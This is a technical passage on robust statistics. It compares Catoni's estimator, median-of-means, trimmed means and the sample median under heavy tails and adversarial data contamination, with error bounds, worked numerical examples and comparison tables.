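The influence function ψ determines how strongly each observation pulls on the estimate. A standard choice is log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0. It is close to x when x is small and close to 2 log|x|, with the sign of x, when x is large. The scale α determines where the change happens, and the analyst computes it from n, δ and a bound v on the variance:

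α = √(2 log(1/δ)/(n(v + η²))), where η² = 2v log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ)).

With n = 1,000, v = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), α is 0.164. An observation one standard deviation from the estimate has almost its full effect. One at a distance of 10 counts as if it were at 8.4, and one at 1,000 as if it were at 58. Catoni allows any non-decreasing function between −log(1 − x + x²/2) and log(1 + x + x²/2). The narrowest choice is constant beyond ±1, so all observations more than 1/α away, here 6.1 standard deviations, have effects of equal size. Catoni suggests the widest choice for analysts who want to change the average as little as possible.

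Classical robust statistics uses equations similar to Catoni's but sets the scale from the expected amount of contamination. Catoni's scale 1/α grows like √n and reaches about 60 standard deviations at 100,000 observations, so his estimator reduces the influence of far fewer values.

The logarithm is there for the proof. For a fixed y, e raised to ψ(α(X − y)) is at most 1 + α(X − y) + α²(X − y)²/2, whose expectation depends only on the mean and the variance. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum in Catoni's equation is below

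nα(μ − y) + nα²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2 + log(1/δ).

Let y₊ be the smallest y at which this expression is 0. The estimate is the root of the sum, which decreases as y increases, so if the sum is negative at y₊, the estimate lies below y₊. The same argument with the signs reversed gives a lower limit. If we ignore the small term (μ − y)², the distance from μ to y₊ is ασ²/2 + log(1/δ)/(nα), and choosing α to minimize this distance gives σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n).

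Without this simplification, the error in each direction is at most √(2v log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − δ. If n ≥ 4 log(1/δ), the denominator is at least n/2, which gives the simpler form

2√(v log(1/δ)/n)

that Bubeck and colleagues use for bandits. At δ = 10^(−6), the condition requires 56 observations. For a bound in both directions at once, δ/2 takes the place of δ.

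An analyst who wants one estimate for all confidence levels can set α = √(2/(nv)). The bound then grows with log(1/δ) instead of √log(1/δ). With n = 1,000 and v = 1, the bound is 0.13 at δ = 0.01 and 0.34 at δ = 10^(−6), compared with 0.10 and 0.17 when α is tuned to δ.

Catoni's simulations used mixtures of two or three Gaussians and sample sizes from 100 to 2,000. His estimators shortened confidence intervals by more than 25% in some of these cases, which suggests the gain is not limited to contrived distributions.

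The main drawback is the need for v, an upper bound on the variance. A bound four times the true variance doubles the width of the interval. If no bound is available, Catoni uses Lepski's method, which computes intervals for a series of guesses at the variance and returns the midpoint of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. This estimate is nearly as accurate as if the variance were known. As with median-of-means, however, the width of the interval still depends on the variance, and Catoni points out that no method can provide a computable interval when the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. A known bound on the kurtosis, the ratio of the fourth central moment to the squared variance, is enough to make the interval computable.

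### The best constant without the variance

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, reach the constant √2 without knowing the variance. Their estimator has three steps:

1. Compute a median-of-means estimate κ with log(1/δ) blocks.
2. Give each observation a discard fraction min(a(X_i − κ)², 1), choosing a so that the fractions add up to (1/3) log(1/δ).
3. Add to κ the average of the deviations X_i − κ, each reduced by its discard fraction.

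With 1,000 observations and δ = 10^(−6), the method discards the equivalent of 4.6 observations, mostly from those furthest from κ. An error in κ barely affects the result, since κ is only the point from which distances are measured.

The factor 1/3 comes from rare payouts. If an option pays a fixed amount with a small probability, the number of payouts is approximately Poisson with mean λ. This distribution is skewed to the right, so at failure probability δ the plausible counts lie roughly within √(2λ log(1/δ)) of λ + (1/3) log(1/δ). Subtracting (1/3) log(1/δ) from the observed count centres the range on λ.

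Lee and Valiant prove an error of at most (1 + o(1))σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), where the o(1) term vanishes when both δ and log(1/δ)/n tend to 0. They give no explicit value of this term for a particular n, so a learner with 1,000 observations cannot compute a guaranteed width from the theorem, even with a known σ. Minsker's overlapping-block estimator does not require δ to tend to 0, but it assumes more than a finite variance.

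### Exact limits

In June 2026, van Parys and Zwart determined how fast the failure probability can fall for a fixed error Δ. If the variance is at most σ², the best possible failure probability in each direction shrinks exponentially in n at the rate

½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²) per observation.

The limit comes from two distributions with means Δ and −Δ that are as hard to tell apart as possible. Both take only the same two values. For Δ = σ, these are ±1.41σ, and the positive value has probability 0.85 under one distribution and 0.15 under the other. An estimate within Δ of the true mean identifies which distribution produced the data, so the estimator's failure probability cannot fall faster than the probability of confusing the two.

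To find an estimator that attains this rate, van Parys and Zwart search over all non-decreasing influence functions, a convex optimisation problem that they reduce to choosing two numbers. The best functions again lie between two logarithmic curves, so Catoni's shape follows from the optimisation. For every n, the resulting estimator has an error of at most σ√(δ^(−2/n) − 1) in each direction with probability at least 1 − δ.

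The new bound improves most on Catoni's in small samples. At δ = 10^(−6), an error of at most σ requires 40 observations under the new bound, 56 under Catoni's published bound and 444 under median-of-means. At δ = 10^(−12), the new bound is 15.8σ with 10 observations, while Catoni's bound applies only with at least 56. With 1,000 observations and δ = 10^(−6), the bounds are nearly equal, at 0.167σ and 0.169σ.

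Catoni's approach also extends to infinite variance. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) replaces x²/2 in the logarithms with a multiple of |x|^(1+r). Van Parys and Zwart prove that the best known constant for such estimators cannot be improved when n is large and δ is small. At r = 0.5 this constant is about 1.09, so the error for v = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 10^(−6) is about 0.26. The corresponding median-of-means bound is 1.92, and the truncated mean's is 0.96 if the mean is 0.

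Unlike median-of-means and the trimmed mean, the optimal estimators require r and v, as well as tuning to a chosen error or confidence level.

### Comparing the estimators

When the variance is finite, the bounds have the form cσ√(log(1/δ)/n), where c is the leading constant. With n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the width is 0.66 for median-of-means (c = √32), 0.24 for Catoni's estimator (c = 2), and 0.17 for the best possible constant, √2. The number of observations needed for a given width is proportional to c², so median-of-means needs 8 times as many as Catoni's estimator.

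The estimates themselves differ much less. Suppose the rare-payout option, whose mean is 1, produces 100 evenly spaced payouts of 1,000 in 100,000 tries. The standard error of the average is 0.1. The next table shows each method's result for δ = 10^(−6), with the error bound computed from the option's true moments.

| Estimator | Estimate | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means, 111 blocks | 1.11 | 2.10 |
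| Truncated mean | 0.87 | 1.49 |
| Trimmed mean, 16 values from each end | 0.84 | 6.5 |
| Catoni's estimator, c = 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Lee and Valiant | 0.95 | 0.53 in the limit |

The truncated mean discards every payout before try 13,816, and the trimmed mean removes 16 of the 100 payouts. Catoni's estimator only reduces their influence, so its estimate stays closer to 1.

Catoni's estimator gives a much narrower guaranteed interval when a good variance bound is available, but median-of-means is safer when the analyst is unsure of r. The last table lists what the analyst must supply to compute each estimate. The widths are for n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), and computing them also requires σ or a moment bound.

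| Estimator | Needed for the estimate | Tails allowed | Leading constant for finite variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means | δ | any r in (0, 1] | √32 ≈ 5.7 | 0.66 |
| Truncated mean | δ, r, raw moment bound u | any r in (0, 1] | 4, with √u in place of σ | 0.47 if μ = 0 |
| Trimmed mean | δ | any r in (0, 1] | about 13.7; √2 in very large samples | 2.07 |
| Catoni's estimator | δ, variance bound v | r = 1; later versions allow r < 1 | 2 if n ≥ 4 log(1/δ); √2 in large samples | 0.24 |
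| Lee and Valiant | δ | r = 1 | √2 in the limit | 0.17 in the limit |
| van Parys and Zwart | δ, r, moment bound v | any r in (0, 1] | √2 for small δ and large n | 0.17 |

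## The sample median and how far contamination can move it

The error bounds above assume that every observation is genuine and that some moment of order above 1 is finite. The sample median is the middle value of the sorted data, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. Its accuracy depends only on how the distribution behaves near its median, so it needs no finite moment and tolerates false records.

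### A confidence interval from ranks

Suppose n independent observations come from a continuous distribution with median m. Each falls below m with probability 1/2, so the number below m is binomial with parameters n and 1/2, whatever the shape of the data's distribution. The interval from the kth smallest to the kth largest observation contains m exactly when at least k observations lie on each side of m.

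With n = 100 and k = 40, this is the interval from the 40th to the 61st value. It contains m if between 40 and 60 of the 100 observations fall below m, which happens with probability 96.5%. The interval from the 41st to the 60th value has coverage 94.3%, short of 95%. With n = 1,000, the interval from the 469th to the 532nd value has coverage 95.4%.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof that also applies to non-continuous distributions, for which the coverage can only be higher. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, trace the interval to a 1945 paper by Scheffé and Tukey. They show that the observations need not share a distribution, as long as they have the same median.

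The analyst can compute this interval from the data alone, but the intervals for the mean in the previous two sections all require a bound on a moment. The median interval also works with small samples. Its widest version runs from the smallest to the largest observation and misses m only if all observations fall on the same side of m, so a failure probability of δ requires log₂(2/δ) observations. That is 6 observations for δ = 0.05 and 41 for δ = 10^(−12). Median-of-means with its standard number of blocks needs 222 for the smaller δ. Paul and Kuchibhotla note that no method can guarantee a bounded interval with fewer than log₂(1/δ) observations, which is one fewer than the median interval needs.

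### Why a flat distribution slows estimation

The ranks determine how much probability the interval spans, and the density near the median determines the interval's width. With 100 observations, the interval reaches about 10 percentage points of probability to each side of the median, a distance of about 0.1/f, where f is the density there. When f is low, the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of a value at or below x, is nearly flat around the median, so values far apart have almost the same rank.

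In large samples, the standard error of the sample median is 1/(2√n f(m)), which *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) uses alongside the exact interval. For Gaussian data this is 1.25σ/√n, so the median needs about 57% more observations to match the average's precision, as median-of-means does. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its centre, it is 0.71σ/√n, so the median needs only half as many observations as the average. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, but its median is as easy to estimate as that of many well-behaved distributions.

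The formula fails if the density at the median is zero. For example, let the density be 3x²/2 between −1 and 1, so that most values lie near the two ends. The mean and the median are both 0, but F differs from 1/2 by only x³/2 near 0. At the sample median, F typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), so the sample median's typical error is about n^(−1/6). Reducing that error to 0.1 takes a million observations, and halving it again takes 64 times as many. The average of a million such observations typically errs by less than 0.001.

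Paul and Kuchibhotla analyse the general case, in which F differs from 1/2 by a multiple of |x − m|^ρ near the median, and find that the width shrinks as n^(−1/(2ρ)). The interval from ranks keeps its coverage for every ρ. Intervals based on the standard error formula or on the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data, can lose coverage if ρ differs from 1. If the distribution has a gap with no probability inside it and half on each side, every number in the gap is a median and no valid interval can become narrower than the gap.

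### Huber's model and three adversaries

Huber introduced the standard model of contamination in 1964. Each observation comes from the true distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution G with probability ε, so the observed distribution is (1 − ε)F + εG. The model limits how often false values occur but not how large they are. Bozgan and Tekin (2022), in *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback*, give bit errors in stored data as a realistic example, since one flipped bit can change a number by any amount.

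Huber's model allows G to be the worst possible distribution, so it is natural to imagine an adversary who chooses the false values. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, distinguish three adversaries by what they know and control:

- An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of the false values in advance, without seeing any data. Random measurement errors fit this description.
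- A prescient adversary knows all the genuine values, past and future, and which observations will be false, and chooses the false values accordingly. This could be someone who tampers with a data set that already exists but cannot choose which records to change.
- A malicious adversary can also make the chance of replacement depend on the genuine value, provided that the overall probability is still ε. For example, a hacker might put more effort into altering high values than low ones.

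The breakdown value is a simple measure of resistance, defined as the smallest share of observations that, if replaced, can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw (2019), in his course *Robust Statistics*, gives it as 1/n for the average and about 50% for the median. No estimator that shifts and rescales with the data can exceed 50%, because the replaced values would then be the majority.

Rousseeuw's example uses the natural logarithms of ten annual incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, or roughly $14,000 to $35,000, and the tenth is 15.21, or about $4 million. Including the tenth raises the average from 9.97 to 10.49 but the median only from 9.96 to 9.98.

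### The largest possible shift

The breakdown value does not reveal how far a smaller share of false values can move the median. To push the median up as far as possible, an adversary places every false value above all the genuine ones. The observed probability of a value at or below x is then (1 − ε)F(x), and the observed median is the point where this equals 1/2:

F(x) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

The observed median is therefore the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the true distribution instead of its 1/2 quantile. Placing all the false values at the bottom moves it down to the (1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)) quantile. Both quantile levels are ε/(2(1 − ε)) away from 1/2. No choice of G can move the median further, because each false value counts as at most one value on the wrong side. For the same reason, in the limit of a large sample, a prescient adversary can move the median no further than an oblivious one.

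A malicious adversary can move the median further. When replacements fall at random, about half of them hit values that were already above the median, and replacing these with larger values changes nothing. A malicious adversary who wants to raise the median replaces only values below it. For a point x above the true median, the observed probability of a value at or below x is then F(x) − ε, so the observed median moves to the 1/2 + ε quantile of F.

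The table shows the largest shift for Gaussian data with standard deviation 1.

| Contamination fraction ε | Quantile, oblivious or prescient | Shift | Quantile, malicious | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.013 | 0.51 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.066 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 1.28 |

Part of this error is unavoidable for any estimator. Suppose genuine values are uniform on [0, 1] and a tenth of the observations are false values, uniform on [1, 1.11]. The observed data are then uniform on [0, 1.11]. The same distribution arises if the genuine values are uniform on [0.11, 1.11] and the false ones on [0, 0.11]. The true median is 0.5 in one case and 0.611 in the other, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.056 in one of them.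 The sample median converges to 0.556, halfway between the two true medians, so it attains this minimum. Rousseeuw states the general result that, among estimators that shift with the data, the median has the smallest worst-case bias at every ε.

### The error bound with a finite sample

With finite data, random error adds to the shift. Let R(t) be an upper bound on the distance from the median to the 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t quantiles of the true distribution. Altschuler and colleagues prove that, against an oblivious or prescient adversary, the sample median errs by at most

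R( ε/(2(1 − ε)) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Against a malicious adversary, the bound is R(ε + √(2 log(3/δ)/n)). Both require n to be large enough that the argument of R stays within the range where the analyst knows R. If R is at most proportional to t, the bound splits into the unavoidable bias and a random term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). This is the sub-Gaussian rate, although the distribution need not have a mean.

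For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], R(t) = t. With ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bias is 0.056 and the random term 0.086, so the error is at most 0.142. A malicious adversary raises the bias to 0.1 and the random term to 0.09, for a total of 0.19.

The proof for the two weaker adversaries gives a smaller random term than the stated bound. Take the quantile of the true distribution at level 1/(2(1 − ε)) + a, and call an observation high if it is false or if its genuine value is at or above this quantile. The probability of a high observation is 1/2 − (1 − ε)a. The sample median can reach the quantile only if at least half of the observations are high, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by e^(−2n(1−ε)²a²). Setting this bound equal to δ/2 gives a = 0.048 in the uniform example, for a total error of 0.103. With 100,000 observations, the random part falls to 0.005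 and the total to 0.060, of which 0.055 would remain however much data were added.

These bounds require R, which depends on the unknown distribution. An analyst who knows only a limit on the number of false records can instead widen the rank-based interval for the median. Changing s observations moves any order statistic by at most s ranks. If at most 10 of 100 records are false, the interval from the 30th to the 71st value contains the true median with probability at least 96.5%, even if an adversary chose the false records. If each record is instead false with probability 0.1, more than 17 are false with probability about 1%, so the interval from the 23rd to the 78th value still has coverage above 95%.

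### When the contamination fraction is unknown

Computing the sample median doesn't require knowing ε, but computing the width of a confidence interval around it requires ε or an upper limit on it. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, Luo and Gao (2024) study how much wider the interval must be when ε is unknown, for Gaussian data with standard deviation 1. If ε is known and small, a 95% interval extends 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) to each side of the sample median, which is 0.061 for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01.

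If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 0.05, the shortest possible interval has length of order 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). This holds even when the data contain no false values, in which case halving the length requires raising the number of observations to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10^12. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) attributes this to the need for the interval to allow for the possibility that a clean-looking sample is a contaminated one with a different centre.

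Not knowing ε still lengthens the interval when the adversary is weaker, but by less. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) considers false observations that have arbitrary centres but the same Gaussian measurement noise as the genuine ones. The best interval is still much longer than with a known ε, and if the noise variance is also unknown, its length cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/8). Halving the length then takes at least 256 times as many observations. In practice, analysts usually assume an upper limit on ε from outside knowledge and accept a width that never falls below the corresponding bias.

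### Median absolute deviation

A single false value can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large, so a robust measure of spread has to replace it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the observations from their median. It has a breakdown value of about 50%, and it exists for every distribution, including the Cauchy. For Gaussian data it is about 0.67σ, so analysts often multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. *LaRA* (2026), a method for detecting benchmark data that leaked into the training of an AI model, uses the scaled MAD so that thresholds designed for standard deviations still apply.

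In Rousseeuw's income data, the high income raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68 but the scaled MAD only from 0.18 to 0.22. The high income lies 2.8 standard deviations from the average, so the common rule of flagging values more than 3 away doesn't flag it. It lies about 24 scaled MADs from the median. On clean Gaussian data, however, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many observations as the standard deviation for the same accuracy. In 1993, Rousseeuw and Croux proposed a measure based on distances between pairs of observations that needs only about 1.2 times as many and has the same breakdown value as the MAD.

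Altschuler and colleagues use the MAD to make the bound on the sample median independent of the unit of measurement. They assume that, near the median, F rises by at least d/(B × MAD) over any distance d, where B is a number that describes the shape of the distribution. The unavoidable bias against an oblivious or prescient adversary is then at most

B × MAD × ε/(2(1 − ε)).

If the assumption covers 10 percentage points on each side of the median, B is 4 for a uniform distribution, about 3.8 for a Gaussian and about 3.5 for a Cauchy, so the MAD is the main unknown for these common shapes. But B can be very large for a distribution with little probability near its median, and Altschuler and colleagues acknowledge that B would be hard or impossible to estimate in practice. The learner must assume a value for B, just as Catoni's estimator requires a variance bound.

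Contamination also shifts the MAD. Under an additional assumption about the spread of the absolute deviations, Altschuler and colleagues bound this shift by a multiple of the median's bias. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the multiple is 5, so with ε = 0.1 their bound is 0.28, which is useless because the true MAD is only 0.25. The bound is also far looser than necessary, since a direct calculation shows that an oblivious or prescient adversary can move the MAD by at most 0.028 in this case.

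### The higher median can have the lower mean

Suppose option A pays an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and option B pays an exponentially distributed amount with mean 0.6. A's mean and median are both 0.5. B's median is only 0.42, because occasional large payments raise its mean above its median. A learner who compares medians prefers A and earns 0.1 less per round in expectation than it would from B, or 100,000 less over a million rounds. This happens even when the data are uncontaminated, and more data only make the learner more certain that A has the higher median.

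Ranking options by median gives the same order as ranking them by mean if all reward distributions are symmetric and have a mean. The option with the higher median also has the higher mean if the gap between the medians exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations, because a distribution's mean lies within one standard deviation of its median. Similarly, Bozgan and Tekin show that the mean and median differ by at most 1.18σ when rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. A few observations are enough to detect gaps this large, so the guarantee helps little in the difficult cases, where the medians are close.

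For some questions, the median is a better target than the mean. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a researcher who surveys salaries to find the department with the highest typical pay, but some respondents convert currencies wrongly or report yearly instead of monthly pay. If true salaries range from zero to a million dollars and a tenth of the answers are false, the false answers can move the average by roughly $100,000 even if they stay within that range. The median moves much less if salaries cluster around it.

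When total reward matters, as in advertising, the learner needs the mean. Contaminated data do not bound the mean unless the analyst can bound the tails. If the variance is bounded, the analyst can estimate the mean up to an unavoidable bias.

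## Estimating a mean from partly corrupted data

An adversary can distort an estimate of the mean by removing real extreme values as well as by adding false ones, because the real extremes contribute to the mean. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) considers an adversary who sees the whole sample and knows the analyst's estimator before changing up to εn values. In Huber's model, the false records are instead chosen at random.

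### How many blocks corruption requires

Each false value affects the average of only one block, so εn false values can corrupt at most εn block averages. Most of the blocks in median-of-means are therefore uncorrupted if the number of blocks k exceeds 2εn. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the adversary can change 50 values, so the analyst needs more than 100 blocks, each with fewer than 10 values.

With 125 blocks of 8, for example, the estimate is the 63rd smallest average. If the adversary raises 50 averages from the lower half, the estimate becomes the average that was the 113th smallest before the attack, which is well above the middle but still an average of eight genuine values.

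The standard number of blocks for clean data, 8 log(1/δ), does not depend on the sample size n. At δ = 10^(−6) it is 111 blocks, which can withstand 55 false values. That is 5.5% of 1,000 observations but only 0.55% of 10,000, so an analyst who expects a constant share of false values has to add blocks as the sample grows.

The condition k > 2εn allows for an adversary who knows which values share a block. If the analyst shuffles the data after the attack, some false values land in the same block, so 50 false values among 100 blocks of 10 spoil only about 40 blocks on average.

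### The error bound

De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that for every distribution with finite variance, median-of-means with a suitable k has an error of at most a constant times

σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the usual error on clean data, and the second is the unavoidable bias. If the variance is infinite, with tail exponent r and moment bound v, the error is at most a constant times

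v^(1/(1+r)) × ((log(2/δ)/n)^(r/(1+r)) + ε^(r/(1+r))).

No estimator can improve either bound by more than a constant factor. Both cases use the same k, the larger of 2.5εn and a multiple of log(2/δ), so the analyst needs δ and an upper limit on ε but not r or v.

The two terms are equal when n = log(2/δ)/ε, which is about 290 observations for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10^(−6). In smaller samples, random error dominates and contamination does not change the order of the bound. In larger samples, the error levels off at order σ√ε. Earlier guarantees for median-of-means covered only the smaller samples and assumed the adversary could not choose which genuine values to remove.

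The proof compares the block averages before and after the attack. The adversary changes at most εn of them, so the new median lies at most εn ranks above or below the old one in the original ordering. With m values per block there are n/m blocks, and εn ranks make up a share εm of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate therefore lies between the quantiles at levels 1/2 − s and 1/2 + s of the distribution of a clean block average, where

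s = εm + √(log(2/δ)/(2k)).

The square root accounts for the random fluctuation of the ranks. When the variance is finite, these quantiles are within σ/√(m(1/2 − s)) of μ by Chebyshev's inequality. When it is infinite, the von Bahr–Esseen inequality gives the corresponding bound.

Larger blocks have more precise averages but bring s closer to 1/2, where the bound becomes infinite. In very large samples, s is almost equal to εm, and the best block size is 1/(4ε), which gives an error of at most 4σ√ε. For ε = 0.05, the best block size is 5 and the error is at most 0.89σ. At δ = 0.01, blocks of 5 give a bound of 1.22σ with 1,000 observations and 0.92σ with 100,000. The standard bound was 0.38σ on 1,000 clean observations.

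The constant in de Juan and Mazuelas's theorem is about 135 when k is at least 2.5εn, so the theorem's interval is far too wide to use. A learner that needs an explicit width should start from the quantile bound.

### Why some error always remains

Lugosi and Mendelson use a simple distribution to show that no estimator can avoid the √ε term. For ε = 0.05, let a quantity be 0 with probability 0.95 and 4.47σ or −4.47σ with probability 0.025 each. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is σ. A sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of the large positive values, and the adversary replaces all of them with 0. The result looks like a clean sample of a quantity that is never positive and has mean −0.11σ. Since the same data could come from either distribution, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.056σ for one of them. For general ε, the two means differ by σ√ε/2.

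The rare-payout option, which pays 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, has the same weakness. An adversary who can change 0.2% of a large number of records can erase every payout, making the data look like those of an option that never pays. Here σ√ε is about 1.4, which is more than the option's mean of 1.

The √ε term also remains when a program learns from its own rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses a version of Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean in Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. It proves that every method has a worst-case error of at least the order of σ√ε, even with a reward for every action in every round. But if an action's genuine reward never varies, σ is 0, and the median recovers the reward exactly as long as fewer than half of its records are false.

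### Lighter tails

If genuine data rarely take extreme values, removing the extremes changes the mean less, and a good estimator can have a smaller bias. The trimmed mean achieves this without any change to its settings. In Lugosi and Mendelson's split-sample version, with N observations in each half, the share of values beyond each cut-off point is

8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N.

The resulting bias is of the same order as the tails' contribution to the mean. For any distribution with finite variance σ², it is at most of order σ√ε. For sub-Gaussian data, whose tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's, it is at most of order σε√log(1/ε). Lugosi and Mendelson give a sub-Gaussian distribution for which no estimator has a bias of smaller order.

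The table lists the order of the remaining bias for ε = 0.05, in units of σ and without constants. In the row for infinite variance, the unit is v^(2/3). A dash means that de Juan and Mazuelas list no result.

| Genuine data | Best possible | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Infinite variance, r = 0.5 | ε^(1/3) = 0.37 | 0.37 | – |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.087 | ε^(2/3) = 0.14 | 0.087 |
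| Symmetric, regular near the centre | ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

For sub-exponential data, whose tails are no heavier than those of an exponential distribution, corrupting a fraction ε of the sample gives the trimmed mean a bias of order ε log(1/ε) and median-of-means a bias of order ε^(2/3). The trimmed mean has the better order, but at ε = 0.05 the two expressions are 0.15 and 0.14. As ε decreases from there, the trimmed mean's expression becomes the smaller one at about 0.01. These expressions omit constant factors, so they show how the bias scales with ε, not the actual errors.

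### Why median-of-means cannot fully exploit light tails

The median-of-means estimate depends only on the middle of the distribution of block averages. Larger blocks increase the error from false values but reduce the bias from skewness. If a fraction ε of the data is false and blocks have size m, the median shifts by a share εm of the block averages. Their standard deviation is σ/√m, so this error grows like εσ√m, while the bias from skewness shrinks like σ/m. The errors balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), and both are then of order σε^(2/3).

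If the adversary knows the blocks and pushes the estimate in the direction of the skewness, with ε = 0.001, the errors in a very large sample of exponential data with mean 1 are as follows.

| Values per block | Shift from false values | Bias from skewness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 250 | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.043 |

The total error is smallest with about 40 values per block. A block size of 250 is best when the analyst assumes only a finite variance, but it nearly doubles the error here.

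De Juan and Mazuelas prove that for some sub-exponential distributions, no number of blocks gives median-of-means a bias of smaller order than ε^(2/3). For sub-Gaussian data, their evidence is a simulation with 10 million observations from a half-normal distribution (the absolute value of a Gaussian variable). None of the several rules they tried for choosing the number of blocks gave an error of smaller order than ε^(2/3).

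The rate ε^(2/3) is the best possible if the analyst assumes only a finite third moment. *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (Minsker, 2018) proves this for a family of estimators that combine blocks with a smooth influence function like Catoni's. With a finite moment of order 2 + q, where q is at most 1, their bias is of order ε^((1+q)/(2+q)), and no estimator can do better for all such distributions. Median-of-means thus achieves the best rate possible with three finite moments, but further moments do not improve its rate unless the data are also close to symmetric. If sub-Gaussian data, once standardised, match a Gaussian in their first s moments, de Juan and Mazuelas obtain a bias of order ε^(s/(s+1)), which approaches ε as s grows.

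The theorem that gives the better rate for sub-exponential data uses blocks of ε^(−2/3) values and also requires δ to exceed 2 exp(−n^(1/3)/18). A failure probability of 10^(−6) therefore needs about 18 million observations, whereas the finite-variance bound allows δ to shrink exponentially in n.

For symmetric data, the median of a block average equals its mean, so skewness causes no bias and there is no reason to use large blocks. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the bias is then of order ε if the block size stays fixed as n grows and the quantiles near the centre of the distribution are not too far apart. Their condition covers Gaussian data and heavier-tailed Student's t distributions with finite variance.

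Blocks that are too large lose this advantage. For Gaussian data and ε = 0.05, an adversary who knows the blocks can shift the estimate by 0.45σ if each block has 8 values, but by only 0.13σ if each block has one value, which makes the estimate the sample median. De Juan and Mazuelas show that the number of blocks they use for distributions with finite variance leaves a bias of order √ε for every distribution with a finite third moment, including the Gaussian. To get a smaller bias, the analyst has to know the type of distribution before choosing k.

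Their other simulations support these rates. They used two Pareto distributions, one with finite and one with infinite variance, and Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. In each run the adversary replaced the εn largest values with copies of the smallest. The 95th percentile of the error over 100 runs grew with ε at the predicted rate. On the t distribution, the trimmed mean's error fell more slowly than that of median-of-means as ε decreased, which suggests that the trimmed mean may not achieve an error of order ε on symmetric data.

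### How much contamination the proofs allow

Each guarantee holds only up to some maximum ε. De Juan and Mazuelas give this limit as 0.4 for median-of-means, 0.36 for Catoni's estimator with finite variance, and 0.13 for the trimmed mean. The limit for Catoni's estimator comes from Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Contamination*, who assume a known moment bound. Catoni's limit falls to 0.26 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.1, while the median-of-means limit does not depend on r.

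These limits come from the proofs, so an estimator need not fail just above its limit or be accurate just below it. At ε = 0.4, median-of-means needs 2.5εn = n blocks, which makes it the sample median, and Chebyshev's inequality only bounds its distance from the mean by about 3.2σ. For the trimmed mean, Lugosi and Mendelson's rule clips half the data at each end when ε = 1/16, so the two cut-off points meet. For larger ε, the analyst would have to clip less than the rule prescribes.

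For finite-variance data, median-of-means and the trimmed mean need an upper limit on ε even to compute the estimate, unlike the sample median.

### From contamination to heavy tails

The best error bounds for corrupted data and for clean heavy-tailed data have the same form. Replacing ε with log(1/δ)/n turns the bias σ√ε into σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the best possible order of error for clean heavy-tailed data. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) proves a general result that partly explains this similarity.

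Suppose a deterministic estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 0.9, however an adversary changes a share ε of the data. By the theorem, the same estimator gives an acceptable answer on clean data with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−ε²n). This holds for any estimation problem with n independent observations from one distribution, including linear regression.

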